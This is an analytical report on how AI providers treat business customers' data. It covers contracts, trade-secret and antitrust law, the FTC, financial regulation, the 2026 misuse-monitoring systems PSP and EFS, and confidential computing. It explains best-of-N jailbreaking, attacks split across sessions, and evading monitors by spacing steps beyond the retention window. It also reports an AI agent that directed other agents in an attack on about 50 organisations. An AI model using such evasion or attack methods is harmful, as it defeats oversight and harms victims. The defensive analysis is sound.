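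Terms for particular products can also override the main contract. Anthropic's clause on retaining content from designated models, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), sets no time limit. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) override its main agreement and offer no warranty that content in beta features will be secure. Under the May 2025 agreement, a signed order form outranked both documents. Most later changes didn't affect the order form, so negotiated terms are best placed there.

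### Proving a breach

Only the provider knows what it used in training. A suspicious customer could put an invented product name and a random 20-character code in its prompts, then ask later models to complete the code. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the provider trained on those prompts, since nobody could guess the code, but a wrong answer would prove very little because models don't repeat most of what they train on. This test also wouldn't detect an employee who read the prompts and copied an idea.

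The standard terms let customers demand audits, but these mostly cover personal data and general controls. To check a provider's promise about training, an auditor would need the same training data and access logs that could help settle the Navier–Stokes dispute. Even those might not reveal that a product manager had used summaries of customers' chats to plan a product.

Whistleblowers might reveal that kind of use. Federal law protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. An engineer who found customers' folders in a training run could report it this way. The protection doesn't cover telling the affected customer or a journalist, and it may not apply if the provider has breached a contract without breaking the law.

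Dinneen and Vagle want more disclosure of training data and more outside audits. The EU's AI Act already requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of their training for regulators. Customers have no general right to see it, but a regulator with a specific complaint could at least start with it.

### Trade secrets

American law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily discover it, and if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Giving a secret to a supplier doesn't destroy this protection if the supplier has a duty to keep it confidential. Manufacturers routinely receive their customers' designs under such a duty, and the business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic create one too.

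Customers should check whether the duty of confidentiality outlasts the contract. Anthropic's does, and so did OpenAI's under its 2023 *Business Terms*, but OpenAI left confidentiality off the list of surviving clauses in its May 2025 agreement. OpenAI normally deletes customer content within 30 days of termination, which limits the risk, but some American courts have refused to protect secrets after a confidentiality agreement expired.

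Consumer accounts are riskier. If the developer from the payments company pastes code into a personal account, a thief's lawyer could argue that the company hadn't taken reasonable measures. The company would have a better answer if it had banned personal accounts, supplied business ones and enforced the rule.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a ruling from February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan decided that attorney–client privilege, which keeps conversations with a lawyer out of evidence, didn't cover documents a defendant had produced with Claude. Bradley Heppner, a financier charged with fraud, had used a consumer version of Claude to work through his possible defences and then shared the results with his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Heppner couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the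 company to collect his prompts and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Rakoff also denied the separate protection for trial preparation, because Heppner's lawyers hadn't directed the work.

That same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over material about their use of ChatGPT. People usually lose the legal protection for trial preparation by showing the material to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will see it. The judge didn't think that using an AI tool did either.

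Neither case was about trade secrets. In *Heppner*, Rakoff relied on a consumer privacy policy, whereas Anthropic's business terms require it to keep customer content confidential, so the ruling doesn't show that a company loses its secrets by using Claude on a business account. But other judges could apply his reasoning on confidentiality to company secrets entered into personal accounts.

A company that sues must also identify each secret. Dinneen and Vagle point out that it can't claim that millions of words of prompts contain a secret somewhere. Much of the prompts' value may lie in the mass of ordinary knowledge they contain about how the firm works, but the law protects a compilation of known facts only if the compilation itself is valuable because it is secret.

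The choice of law affects when a company suing over a trade secret has to describe it. Under California's statute, the company must do so with reasonable particularity before it can demand related evidence. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled in 2025 that the federal statute has no such requirement at the outset. A customer who suspects its provider but can't yet say what the provider took would therefore prefer a federal claim. In arbitration, though, the arbitrator decides how much evidence the provider has to produce.

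If the secret is already in a model's weights, winning in court may come too late to protect it. A court can easily order a provider to delete a file, but researchers still can't reliably remove one fact from a trained model. Dinneen and Vagle think a judge would be unlikely to order the deletion of a whole model over one customer's secret, because the harm to its other users would be disproportionate. The judge could make the provider pay a royalty instead. That would compensate the startup for some of its loss, but its rivals could keep using a model that contains its method.

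### Competition law

American antitrust law is even less useful here. Dinneen and Vagle explain why two complaints a customer might bring would probably fail. The first is that a dominant provider refuses to sell access unless customers let it train on their data. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, deals with companies that exclude rivals, so exploiting a customer isn't enough to violate it. The complaint would be stronger if the provider also stopped customers from using competing models.

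Later, the provider might use what it had learned to enter the customer's market. A court would usually welcome that as more competition, unless the provider was dangerously close to monopolising the new market. A legal software startup could therefore lose its business without having an antitrust claim at any stage.

European law can treat a dominant company's exploitation of its customers as an offence in itself. That was the basis of the case over Amazon's use of sellers' data. The EU's Digital Markets Act later turned Amazon's promise into a rule for designated platforms, but Dinneen and Vagle note that its list of covered services leaves out AI. The general rules on dominant companies still apply, but investigations take years, and a regulator might struggle to show that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is dominant when all three compete for the same customers.

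### The FTC and broken promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, can act without waiting for a customer to sue. In January 2024 its staff warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their privacy and confidentiality commitments, wherever they had made them, including promises not to use customers' data secretly for training. The staff also warned that a provider could infer a business customer's size and growth from the customer's use of a model, and that misusing such data could harm competition. The statement shows that the staff thought existing law covered business customers, but it didn't create any new duties.

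The FTC's most forceful remedy is to make a company delete the models it built with improperly obtained data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, after accusing the company of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to delete algorithms it had built with children's data.

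These examples are weak evidence of what would happen to OpenAI or Anthropic. Both cases were settlements, so no court tested the remedy, and both involved consumers' data. Deleting a photo app's facial recognition model is also far less disruptive than deleting a model that thousands of businesses depend on. The FTC might instead make a lab delete the data, keep it out of future models and submit to regular audits. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive promise, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks a settlement.

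In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. The agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News, and then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC can use subpoenas to get internal records that customers have no way to obtain, but issuing them doesn't show that either company broke a promise.

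### New duties for providers

Dinneen and Vagle suggest a legal duty not to misuse customer data, and offer telephone companies as a precedent. A phone company inevitably learns whom its customers call, when and how often. Section 222 of the US Communications Act generally bars it from using that information for other lines of business without the customer's approval. The rule covers records of how customers use a service, which are the data that AI contracts protect least.

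Two other parts of section 222 would suit AI even better. A phone company that receives a rival's confidential information in order to carry the rival's traffic can't use it for its own marketing. A local phone company may use aggregate data for purposes other than providing its service only if it offers the data to others on reasonable terms. Under a similar rule, an AI lab that used summaries of customers' chats to plan products would have to offer the same summaries to the startups it might compete with.

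Such a law could face a constitutional challenge. In 1999 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that required phone companies to get customers' consent before using their records for marketing, because the regulator hadn't justified the restriction on the companies' speech. A law that only required AI providers to keep their promises would be easier to defend.

Damages fixed by statute would help customers who can prove a breach but not the size of their loss. To deter a provider, the penalty has to exceed the provider's gain divided by the chance of getting caught. If copying a product earns $10 million and the chance of discovery is 5 percent, the penalty has to be more than $200 million. A sum per customer would be more sensible than a sum per prompt, because even $750 per prompt would come to $7.5 billion for a customer with 10 million prompts, which no legislature is likely to intend.

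An easier reform would let customers compare contracts. At present, customers don't know which other companies have won better terms, though the provider does. Dinneen and Vagle say that labs have tended to offer customers better protection once other customers' terms became known. They propose an antitrust exemption for companies that share their data protection terms, modelled on a 1984 law that let American chip firms do early research together. A new law might also have to override clauses like the one in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, which barred customers from making public statements about the agreement without written permission.

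Imposing any of these duties now could be premature. Dinneen and Vagle accept that strict rules could hold back useful products when nobody has shown that labs are copying their customers. That is a good reason to start with shared terms and better records, which would burden labs little if they are behaving well.

### Banks and their suppliers

Financial regulators already supervise some technology suppliers, because a failure at one could disrupt many banks at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have technology contracts that state, among other things, where the supplier processes data, how the firm gets its data back and how the supplier will help after an incident. For critical or important functions, the firm also needs broad rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and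 a plan for ending its use of the supplier. OpenAI's standard terms allow at most one audit a year, where data protection law requires it. This would hardly satisfy DORA's audit requirement, so a bank has to negotiate broader rights or avoid using the model for those functions.

DORA also lets European regulators designate critical suppliers and supervise them directly. The regulators can demand information, inspect premises and fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. A bank would therefore be buying from a supervised supplier if it used Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but not if it bought directly from Anthropic.

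Britain has a similar regime, whose rules took effect in January 2025, but it applies only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. A year later the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury hadn't designated anyone, and urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

Both regimes are mainly meant to prevent outages and security failures. An inspector who checks whether a provider could survive a cyberattack might find that its staff can open a bank's prompts too easily. The inspector would have less reason to ask whether the provider had used those prompts to design its own financial product.

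## Detecting misuse without holding customers' content

Contracts and inspections matter less if a provider has no stored content to misuse. Zero data retention (ZDR) is meant to achieve that, but it also removes the record a provider needs to recognise an attack spread over many requests. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed keeping the record in storage the customer controls and letting only software read it.

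### Why one request isn't enough

A filter that checks each request and keeps no record of it can stop somebody who asks outright for a computer virus, but it works poorly against somebody who keeps trying. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has a 1 percent chance, 300 of them have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. A filter that kept even an hour of traffic would detect the repeated attempts, which otherwise look like unrelated refusals.

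Patient attackers can also divide a job so that no part of it looks forbidden. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A network administrator might ask either question in normal work. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

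To detect misuse over time, a provider could keep a running risk score for each account and delete the prompts. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports the view of Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining something, and that the labs disagree about how much original content they need besides such signals. Scores reveal far less about a customer than prompts do, but they record only what the classifier was set to detect at the time. If researchers later learn of a new attack, a provider can search previous weeks' prompts for it only if it kept them.

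### From June to December

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customers' content for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against hacking and biological weapons. Anthropic calls models under this rule Covered Models, and *Covered Models* listed six by November. The rule affected only organisations with ZDR, because Anthropic already kept other customers' content.

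ZDR isn't available in any workspace that has access to a Covered Model. A company that wanted Fable 5 for its programmers and ZDR for its legal department therefore had to put the two groups in separate workspaces or, on Microsoft's cloud, in separate subscriptions.

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. According to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, Amazon keeps Amazon Bedrock content for its own staff to review and doesn't require customers to share Fable 5.1 content with Anthropic.

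PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that many customers still objected. Some of the difficulty was administrative. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a regulated firm that adds another holder of its data has to notify its own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal storage rules. Other firms work under rules about who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, and even a trustworthy Anthropic reviewer wouldn't qualify.

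Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks".

OpenAI didn't follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it presented as a way to spot patterns across requests while still offering ZDR. On 1 September Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes work with more than 100 customers and with a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could have ZDR on the Fable models after all.

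That concession weakens the August argument. If 30 days of logs were essential, it's odd that eligible customers could go without them for an autumn. Anthropic probably wanted to keep the business of large, well-known firms and judged them unlikely to be attackers. Those are sensible reasons, but they suggest the rule was always more negotiable than "essential" implied.

OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta in late November. EFS covers Claude bought directly or through Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come.

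For customers who use Claude through Amazon, the temporary zero data retention arrangement runs until 31 December and covers only internal use. Those who haven't set up EFS by then may have to accept ordinary retention or go back to an older model.

### How the two systems work

Suppose the payments company uses OpenAI's models under ZDR with PSP, and its developer's coding agent sends a request. After the model answers, a classifier checks the exchange. If the classifier refers it for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the payments company's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the stored record, but no copy of it.

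Automated systems can then examine related records together. If they find a worrying pattern, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, and the company receives the full alert. OpenAI can act on what it receives, and the company can investigate using its own records. If the company appeals, it chooses what to show OpenAI.

Under EFS, the company receives what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. It can collect the case from its storage or through an API and feed it into its security team's existing alert software. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the company's reviewer has to look those up in the company's storage.

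| | OpenAI: ZDR with PSP | Anthropic: EFS |
|---|---|---|
| What is stored | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | Prompts and answers, for analysis over a rolling window |
| Where | The customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage | The customer's Amazon or Google storage |
| Encryption keys | The customer's, if it turns this on | The customer's, if it turns this on |
| What reads the content | OpenAI's automated monitoring | Anthropic's automated monitoring, or the cloud company's on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed Claude |
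| What comes out | Category and severity to OpenAI, full alert to the customer | Safety Case to the customer |
| Who reviews a flag | The customer | The customer |
| Appeal | The customer can share evidence with OpenAI | No process in the September announcement |
| Exceptions and conditions | OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, and can withdraw ZDR for particular models | Storage, keys and fully automated review are separate options that the customer has to turn on |

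PSP stores less, which is better for privacy, but it relies heavily on the first classifier. Suppose an attacker splits a job into ten harmless-looking requests, the classifier refers none of them, and the sampling rule keeps one request in twenty. The chance that the system stores at least two of the ten is about 9 percent, and it can't connect requests it never stored. A classifier that refers anything faintly suspicious would do much better, but it would also store more. EFS appears to keep a fuller record, so it should depend less on the first classifier.

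The length of the record also matters. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hadn't stated how long its rolling window was, or argued that 30 days was the right period. If the window is 30 days, an attacker who takes one step every five weeks will never have two steps in the record at once. But a ten-step attack would then take most of a year, and the victim may have fixed the flaw by then, so slowing attackers down has some value even when the system doesn't catch them.

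A customer that moves from plain ZDR to either system ends up with more stored data, because "zero" describes only what the provider keeps. Previously, the payments company had no log of its prompts at the provider and didn't have to keep one itself. Now it has up to 30 days of selected exchanges in its own cloud, where a thief could find them or an opponent in a lawsuit could request them. Under PSP, the company isn't allowed to delete them early. Most large firms will accept this, since they already guard the source code the prompts came from.

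Two of OpenAI's options have similar names but differ in which company stores the prompts. "Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing" uses the customer's storage. In "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and its staff may read them only if the law requires it. OpenAI can move a Zero Data Retention customer to this second arrangement for particular models by giving written notice.

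### Who can use the key

Customer-managed keys can still leave OpenAI able to decrypt a customer's content. The customer creates an encryption key in its own cloud account, and OpenAI describes the key as always staying outside its systems. But to set up OpenAI's general key-management feature, the customer must give OpenAI a role that can have the customer's key service encrypt and decrypt with the key. The customer may add restrictions, as long as OpenAI can still call both operations.

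Safety monitoring software needs some form of permission to use the decryption key, because it can't look for patterns in encrypted text. OpenAI says its staff can't read the content because they have no copy of the key, but whether that follows depends on what prevents them from getting access through the software that is allowed to use it.

The keys are still useful. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, the customer can change or revoke its key, and each operation Anthropic performs with it appears in the customer's own cloud logs. If the monitoring software usually makes 2,000 decryption requests a day and makes 400,000 one Sunday, the customer has evidence that something is wrong. The count can be misleading, because encryption systems often use one call to unlock a second key that opens many records. To interpret it, the customer needs to know how many records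 a single call can expose.

In an emergency, a customer can revoke its key to cut off access to its data, but the consequences can be drastic. In OpenAI's general feature, a customer that stops using its own key has to create a new workspace, and OpenAI warns that the data in the old one becomes permanently inaccessible. This protects the data if a thief has the encrypted files, but the company also loses any records it needed for an audit.

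Attackers could target the provider's permission to read customers' records. Even if each customer keeps its records in a separate account, an intruder who takes over a monitoring service with access to all of them may be able to read them too, much as the thieves who took Salesloft's tokens did in 2025. Separate permissions for each customer and hourly limits on reading would also reduce this risk.

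That permission could also matter in court. If a provider's software can have a record decrypted on request, a judge could decide that the provider controls the record even though it is stored in the customer's account. Customers who want these systems mainly for protection against government demands should get legal advice on this point before relying on them.

### Who can change the software

At some point, the monitoring program has the customer's text in readable form. An engineer who can update the program could add a line that copies the text into a debugging log, by accident or on purpose. A government could also order the provider to add one. The contract forbids the engineer's change, and requiring a second engineer's approval makes it harder, but the customer wouldn't see the change in either case.

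Some evidence suggests that promises alone are not enough. The industrial security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly 2 million bait prompts and detected three breached providers, and somebody tried the stolen Amazon keys within hours. McDaniel (2026) concludes in *Dragos Canary Study* that ZDR is a promise and not a control. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets. The finding concerns ZDR rather than PSP or EFS, but both newer systems include a similar promise that the software will read the content and pass on only a narrow result.

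Neither company said in its announcement which machines run the monitoring when a customer buys directly. Under Anthropic's pricing, customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud company for reading the data and for moving it out (egress), which suggests the text may travel to the software, at least for some customers. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed Claude, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. This keeps the text away from Anthropic, but the customer has to trust Amazon or Google not to change the software.

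Attested safety checks would replace some of this trust with evidence. The monitoring program would run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that hides data from the machine's operator. An independent auditor would inspect the program and record its digital fingerprint. The hardware would then sign a report identifying the running program, and the customer's key service would release the key only if the fingerprint matched. If an engineer added a line to copy prompts, the fingerprint would change and the new version would not get the key.

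OpenAI's engineers are working on ways to detect misuse without holding customers' content. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the company's Private Stack team, argues that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can give stronger and more easily audited guarantees than policy alone, without making human access routine. He also lists what makes such designs difficult: deciding what has to be trusted, running the system day to day, and handling appeals, incidents and software updates.

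Updates are probably the hardest of these. Attackers change their methods, and a provider may want to release a better classifier within hours. Some customers will run old versions for weeks if their security teams have to approve each new one, but approving them automatically means trusting the provider again. A reasonable compromise would be for customers to accept any version that an outside auditor has signed and that appears in a public list of fingerprints. The provider could then update quickly, but couldn't give one customer a secret version without leaving a trace. The auditor could also inspect classifiers that the provider won't want to publish because attackers could practise on them.

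Customers can more easily accept having to trust the monitoring software if its alerts carry little information. If each alert has one of 20 categories and one of five severity levels, there are 100 possible alerts, and each carries less than seven bits. Corrupt software would need about 120 alerts to send out a 100-byte access key, and the customer would see the unusual run of alerts. A free-text explanation could reveal the same key in one message. The limit only works if the software has no other way to send data out, so the customer needs evidence about its network connections as well as its code.

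Attestation can also cover the safety check itself. In proof-of-guardrail, a scheme proposed in March 2026, an AI service runs a known safety filter in a TEE and gives users signed proof that it ran. The proof shows which filter checked an answer, but not how well that filter works.

Providers could reverse that idea by letting customers run the monitoring program in their own cloud accounts and requiring proof that nobody had altered it. The text would never have to leave the customer, and the TEE could hide the classifier from the customer's staff. The provider would still need to check that the customer had fed in every request, for example by comparing the program's request count with its own. This would add work for both sides, but it would be more consistent with the claim that customers keep control of their data than a system in which the provider's software accesses their storage.

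### When the customer is the attacker

Sending flags to the customer works well if the customer is the victim. If a thief has stolen an employee's login, or an employee is using the company's account to attack somebody, the company wants to know. It can also judge better than an outsider whether a request to break into a server came from a thief or was part of a scheduled security test.

The arrangement fails if the customer itself is the attacker. A firm that sells spying tools to governments could pass the provider's checks as a cybersecurity business, and its reviewer could then close an alert about an attack on journalists' phones. With PSP, OpenAI at least sees the category and severity and can suspend the account. Under EFS, the flags go to the customer, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't make clear how much Anthropic learns about them. If a customer could dismiss every serious flag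 without Anthropic knowing, that would be a real gap.

Eligibility rules and request filters limit the danger. Both systems are for eligible business customers, so a criminal who opens an ordinary account gets ordinary retention. EFS supplements the filters that block individual requests, so those filters can still stop the most obvious abuse.

Honest companies may have a conflict of interest too. If a customer's AI agent breaks into a supplier's database while looking for an invoice, the customer's reviewer may prefer to fix the agent quietly. A reviewer at the provider would have less reason to protect the customer's reputation. Providers could require customers to answer the most severe alerts within a fixed time, and an independent reviewer could examine cases where the answer isn't credible.

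Customers also take on a lot of work. Suppose a bank has a million AI sessions a month, of which ten are malicious, and the monitoring catches nine of them while wrongly flagging one harmless session in a thousand. The bank gets about 1,009 alerts, 1,000 of them false. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 168 hours a month, or roughly one full-time analyst. A large bank can employ one, but a 50-person software firm may leave its alerts unread and so lose most of the detection in exchange for privacy.

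False alarms are a different problem for OpenAI, which has to decide on enforcement from little more than a category and a severity level. If OpenAI mistakes a security firm's test for an attack and restricts the account, the firm may have to choose between showing its client's secrets to OpenAI and losing access to the model in the middle of a job.

### The case for letting providers keep logs

A provider can detect attacks that no single customer can. An attacker with keys stolen from five companies could do a fifth of the work through each, and each company would receive a minor alert or none. If the provider held all the logs, one reviewer could read the five sets of requests together the same afternoon. If the content were in the companies' separate accounts, OpenAI might notice five similar alerts but would need permission from five legal departments to learn more. Software could link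 the requests if it were allowed to compare customers' records, though some customers would object to that as well.

Anthropic gives stolen customer credentials as one of its reasons for monitoring over time. Each of a thief's requests can look ordinary, and only a comparison with the account's past would show that a key used for months to summarise leases was now being used to look for software flaws. This is a strong argument for keeping some record of how an account has been used, though a weaker one for keeping the text itself. A sudden jump in volume, a login from a new country or a first request for a different model would expose many thieves, and a provider can usually record those without keeping any prompts. The text is most useful against a careful thief who copies the victim's habits.

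Provider-held logs also make investigations faster. The provider's reviewers may have recently seen the same attack elsewhere, and they don't have to wait for a customer to answer its email. Small customers gain most, because they have nobody to read alerts. For them, 30 days of encrypted logs at the provider, open to a few reviewers, may well be safer than a storage account that they misconfigured and forgot about.

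By contrast, large companies with trained security staff and strict duties of confidentiality can do their own reviewing, and a month of their prompts would be an unusually attractive target if the provider stored it. The 2026 systems suit these companies fairly well, as long as the provider still learns enough to stop a dishonest customer. Before they rely on either system to keep content from the provider, they should ask for proof of which program reads their records and for a say in when that program changes.

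## Confidential computing: processing data the provider cannot read

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can protect the model's processing of a prompt as well as the safety check that follows. If the system works as intended, the provider runs its model on a customer's prompt without having a copy it can read. A dishonest engineer therefore can't read the prompt, and the provider can't give a court a readable copy. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Apple, Google and Meta already run such systems. All three built them mainly for consumers' phones and messages. OpenAI began testing one with business customers in November 2026.

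### Why the text is readable at all

Encryption in transit protects a prompt on its way to the provider, and encryption in storage protects any copy on disk. Neither protects the prompt while the model is processing it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, explains that a model produces its answer by doing arithmetic on the prompt and its own weights, so it needs the unencrypted values of both.

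A TEE prevents everything else on the machine, including the operating system, from accessing the memory that holds these values. The hardware enforces this, because an administrator could switch off a software-only barrier. A TEE also disables the debugging tools that engineers normally use to watch a program run. It provides a signed report on the program inside, known as remote attestation, which attested safety checks also rely on.

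Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two uses of the technology. A trusted execution environment can hide customers' prompts from the companies that run the model, or it can hide the model's weights from the company that owns the servers. Anthropic might want to hide its weights when Amazon or Google hosts Claude, and RAND's higher security levels call for this use. A provider could protect its weights this way and still read every prompt, so a customer who hears that a provider "uses confidential computing" would need to ask what data it hides and from whom.

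### One request, step by step

Suppose the developer at the payments company uses a coding agent whose model runs in a TEE. Before sending anything, the program on the laptop generates a random number and asks the server for an attestation report that includes it. The number proves that the report is new. Without it, an attacker who broke into a TEE once could save its report and keys and present them from a fake server indefinitely. WhatsApp's system had this flaw before its launch, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

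The program then checks the signature. Each processor has its own secret signing key, and the chip maker issues a certificate for it. Without this check, anyone could use an ordinary, unprotected server to forge a convincing report. The certificate also records the version of the chip's firmware (its built-in software), which matters because researchers have extracted keys from older versions.

A valid signature proves only that a genuine chip produced the report, and a genuine chip can run a program that copies every prompt. So the laptop also compares the program's fingerprint with a public log whose entries the provider can add but not remove. Without the log, the provider could secretly approve a special version of the program for one customer.

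The log is useful only if somebody has read the code and confirmed that it matches the fingerprint. Outsiders can check the match most reliably with a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published code gets an identical program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest comparing the finished program with its source using analysis tools, or having an independent group build it. They warn that if the model's owner alone controls the build, the customer can't be sure the owner hasn't added a way to reveal the data.

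Next, the laptop needs a key to encrypt its data so that only this TEE can read it. The report contains a public key, and the matching private key never leaves the protected memory. If the report didn't contain the key, an attacker on the server could send a genuine report with their own key and read everything the laptop sent.

The laptop encrypts the prompt with that key and sends it. The provider's outer servers, and any subcontractor in front of them, can route the message but can't read it. Some designs instead decrypt the prompt when it arrives, then forward it to the TEE. The model still runs in protected hardware, but the provider has already seen the text.

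Inside the TEE, the program decrypts the prompt and passes it to an accelerator, the separate chip that does most of the model's calculations, so the protection has to cover the accelerator too. Nvidia's H100 and its successors can encrypt the data that passes between them and the TEE, and keep the readable version in their own memory. With an older accelerator, the host can reserve the chip for the TEE, but the data passes between them unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe that approach as not airtight. If the accelerator's debugging features are left on, an intruder may be able to read the prompt there despite the earlier checks.

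The answer also returns encrypted, which matters as much as the earlier steps because a coding agent's answers repeat much of the code it has read. The program should then erase the prompt. If it has to keep anything, such as a cache for the agent's next round, it should encrypt that data with a key that stays inside a TEE.

### Apple, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple designs the phone, the server chip and the operating system, so it could remove ordinary server features such as remote login for administrators and general-purpose logging. The phone encrypts each request for particular servers whose software appears in a public log, and Apple publishes the software images for researchers to examine. An outside company relays the traffic to hide the user's internet address. In June 2026 Apple announced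 Siri features that use a model derived from Google's Gemini on these servers, according to gonioai's *OpenAI files confidential S-1, lays out 'benefit everyone' pitch* (2026).

The drawback is that Apple makes the chip, runs the server and signs the attestation. Researchers can check the software, but they have to trust what Apple says about much of the hardware. Meta's Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages, uses processors from AMD and accelerators from Nvidia. Meta would therefore need help from one of those suppliers, or a flaw in a supplier's product, to forge an attestation. But Meta also has to make parts from several suppliers work together, and Trail of Bits found most of its examples where those parts connect.

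Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper describes a design, not a running service. It is useful as a checklist, partly because it makes some protections optional. One of these is the customer's ability to audit how the program handles data. Without it, the data may well be confidential, but the customer has to trust the model's owner as well as the host. A business that fears its AI provider as a competitor would want the system mainly for this feature.

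OpenAI introduced Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that Sam Altman announced a pilot with a small group of customers on 25 November. OpenAI calls the product an Alpha, an early test stage, and is adding hardware for a wider release but has given no date or price. OpenAI promises that prompts and answers will stay protected during processing in environments that outsiders can verify. Its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* describes the goal as keeping users' data private "even from OpenAI", in ChatGPT and future consumer devices as well as the API.

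| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Meta Private Processing | Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | OpenAI Private Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In use since 2024 | In use since 2025 | Design paper | Small pilot |
| Users | Apple device owners | WhatsApp users | Any customer of a hosted model | Selected businesses |
| Who signs for the hardware | Apple | AMD and Nvidia | The chip maker or cloud company | Customers should ask |
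| What outsiders can check | Published software images and public log | Public log, audit report; rebuilding the software is still difficult | Source code, ideally with reproducible builds | Attestation promised; customers should ask who may inspect the code |

Businesses that can't join OpenAI's pilot can already rent open-weight models in TEEs. Phala's *Private Inference* offers one tool for checking the attestation reports of Phala and several competing hosts, including Tinfoil and Privatemode. The market is tiny so far. As of 11 November 2026, Phala's models handled about 648,000 tokens a day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A coding agent that resends a 20,000-token conversation 32 times would use about as many. Phala also sells directly, so this isn't all its traffic.

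### How much speed it costs

Calculations inside a protected accelerator run at nearly full speed. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data that moves between the accelerator and the main processor. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), by Zhu and colleagues at Phala, measured the slowdown. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), by Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich, reported similar tests, including some on Intel processors with no accelerator. *PipeLLM* (2024), by Tan and colleagues, examined a harder case, in which the accelerator's memory was too small and the system had to keep moving data in and out.

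| Test | Hardware | Model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One Nvidia H100 | 8 billion parameters | Just under 7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One Nvidia H100 | 70 billion parameters, compressed | Close to zero |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processors only | 7 to 70 billion parameters | Under 10% |
| Tan and colleagues | One Nvidia H100, moving data in and out | 30 billion parameters | Up to 53% |
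| Tan and colleagues | One Nvidia H100, moving data in and out | 66 billion parameters | Up to 88% |

Confidential computing slows bigger models less when they fit on the chip, because they spend longer calculating for each piece of data they move. Chrapek and colleagues also measured a slowdown of 4 to 8 percent on an H100, which shrank with longer prompts and more simultaneous requests. Tan and colleagues reduced the slowdown in their own tests to less than 20 percent by encrypting data before the accelerator needed it. Phala sells confidential hosting and has an interest in low figures, but the ETH results are similar.

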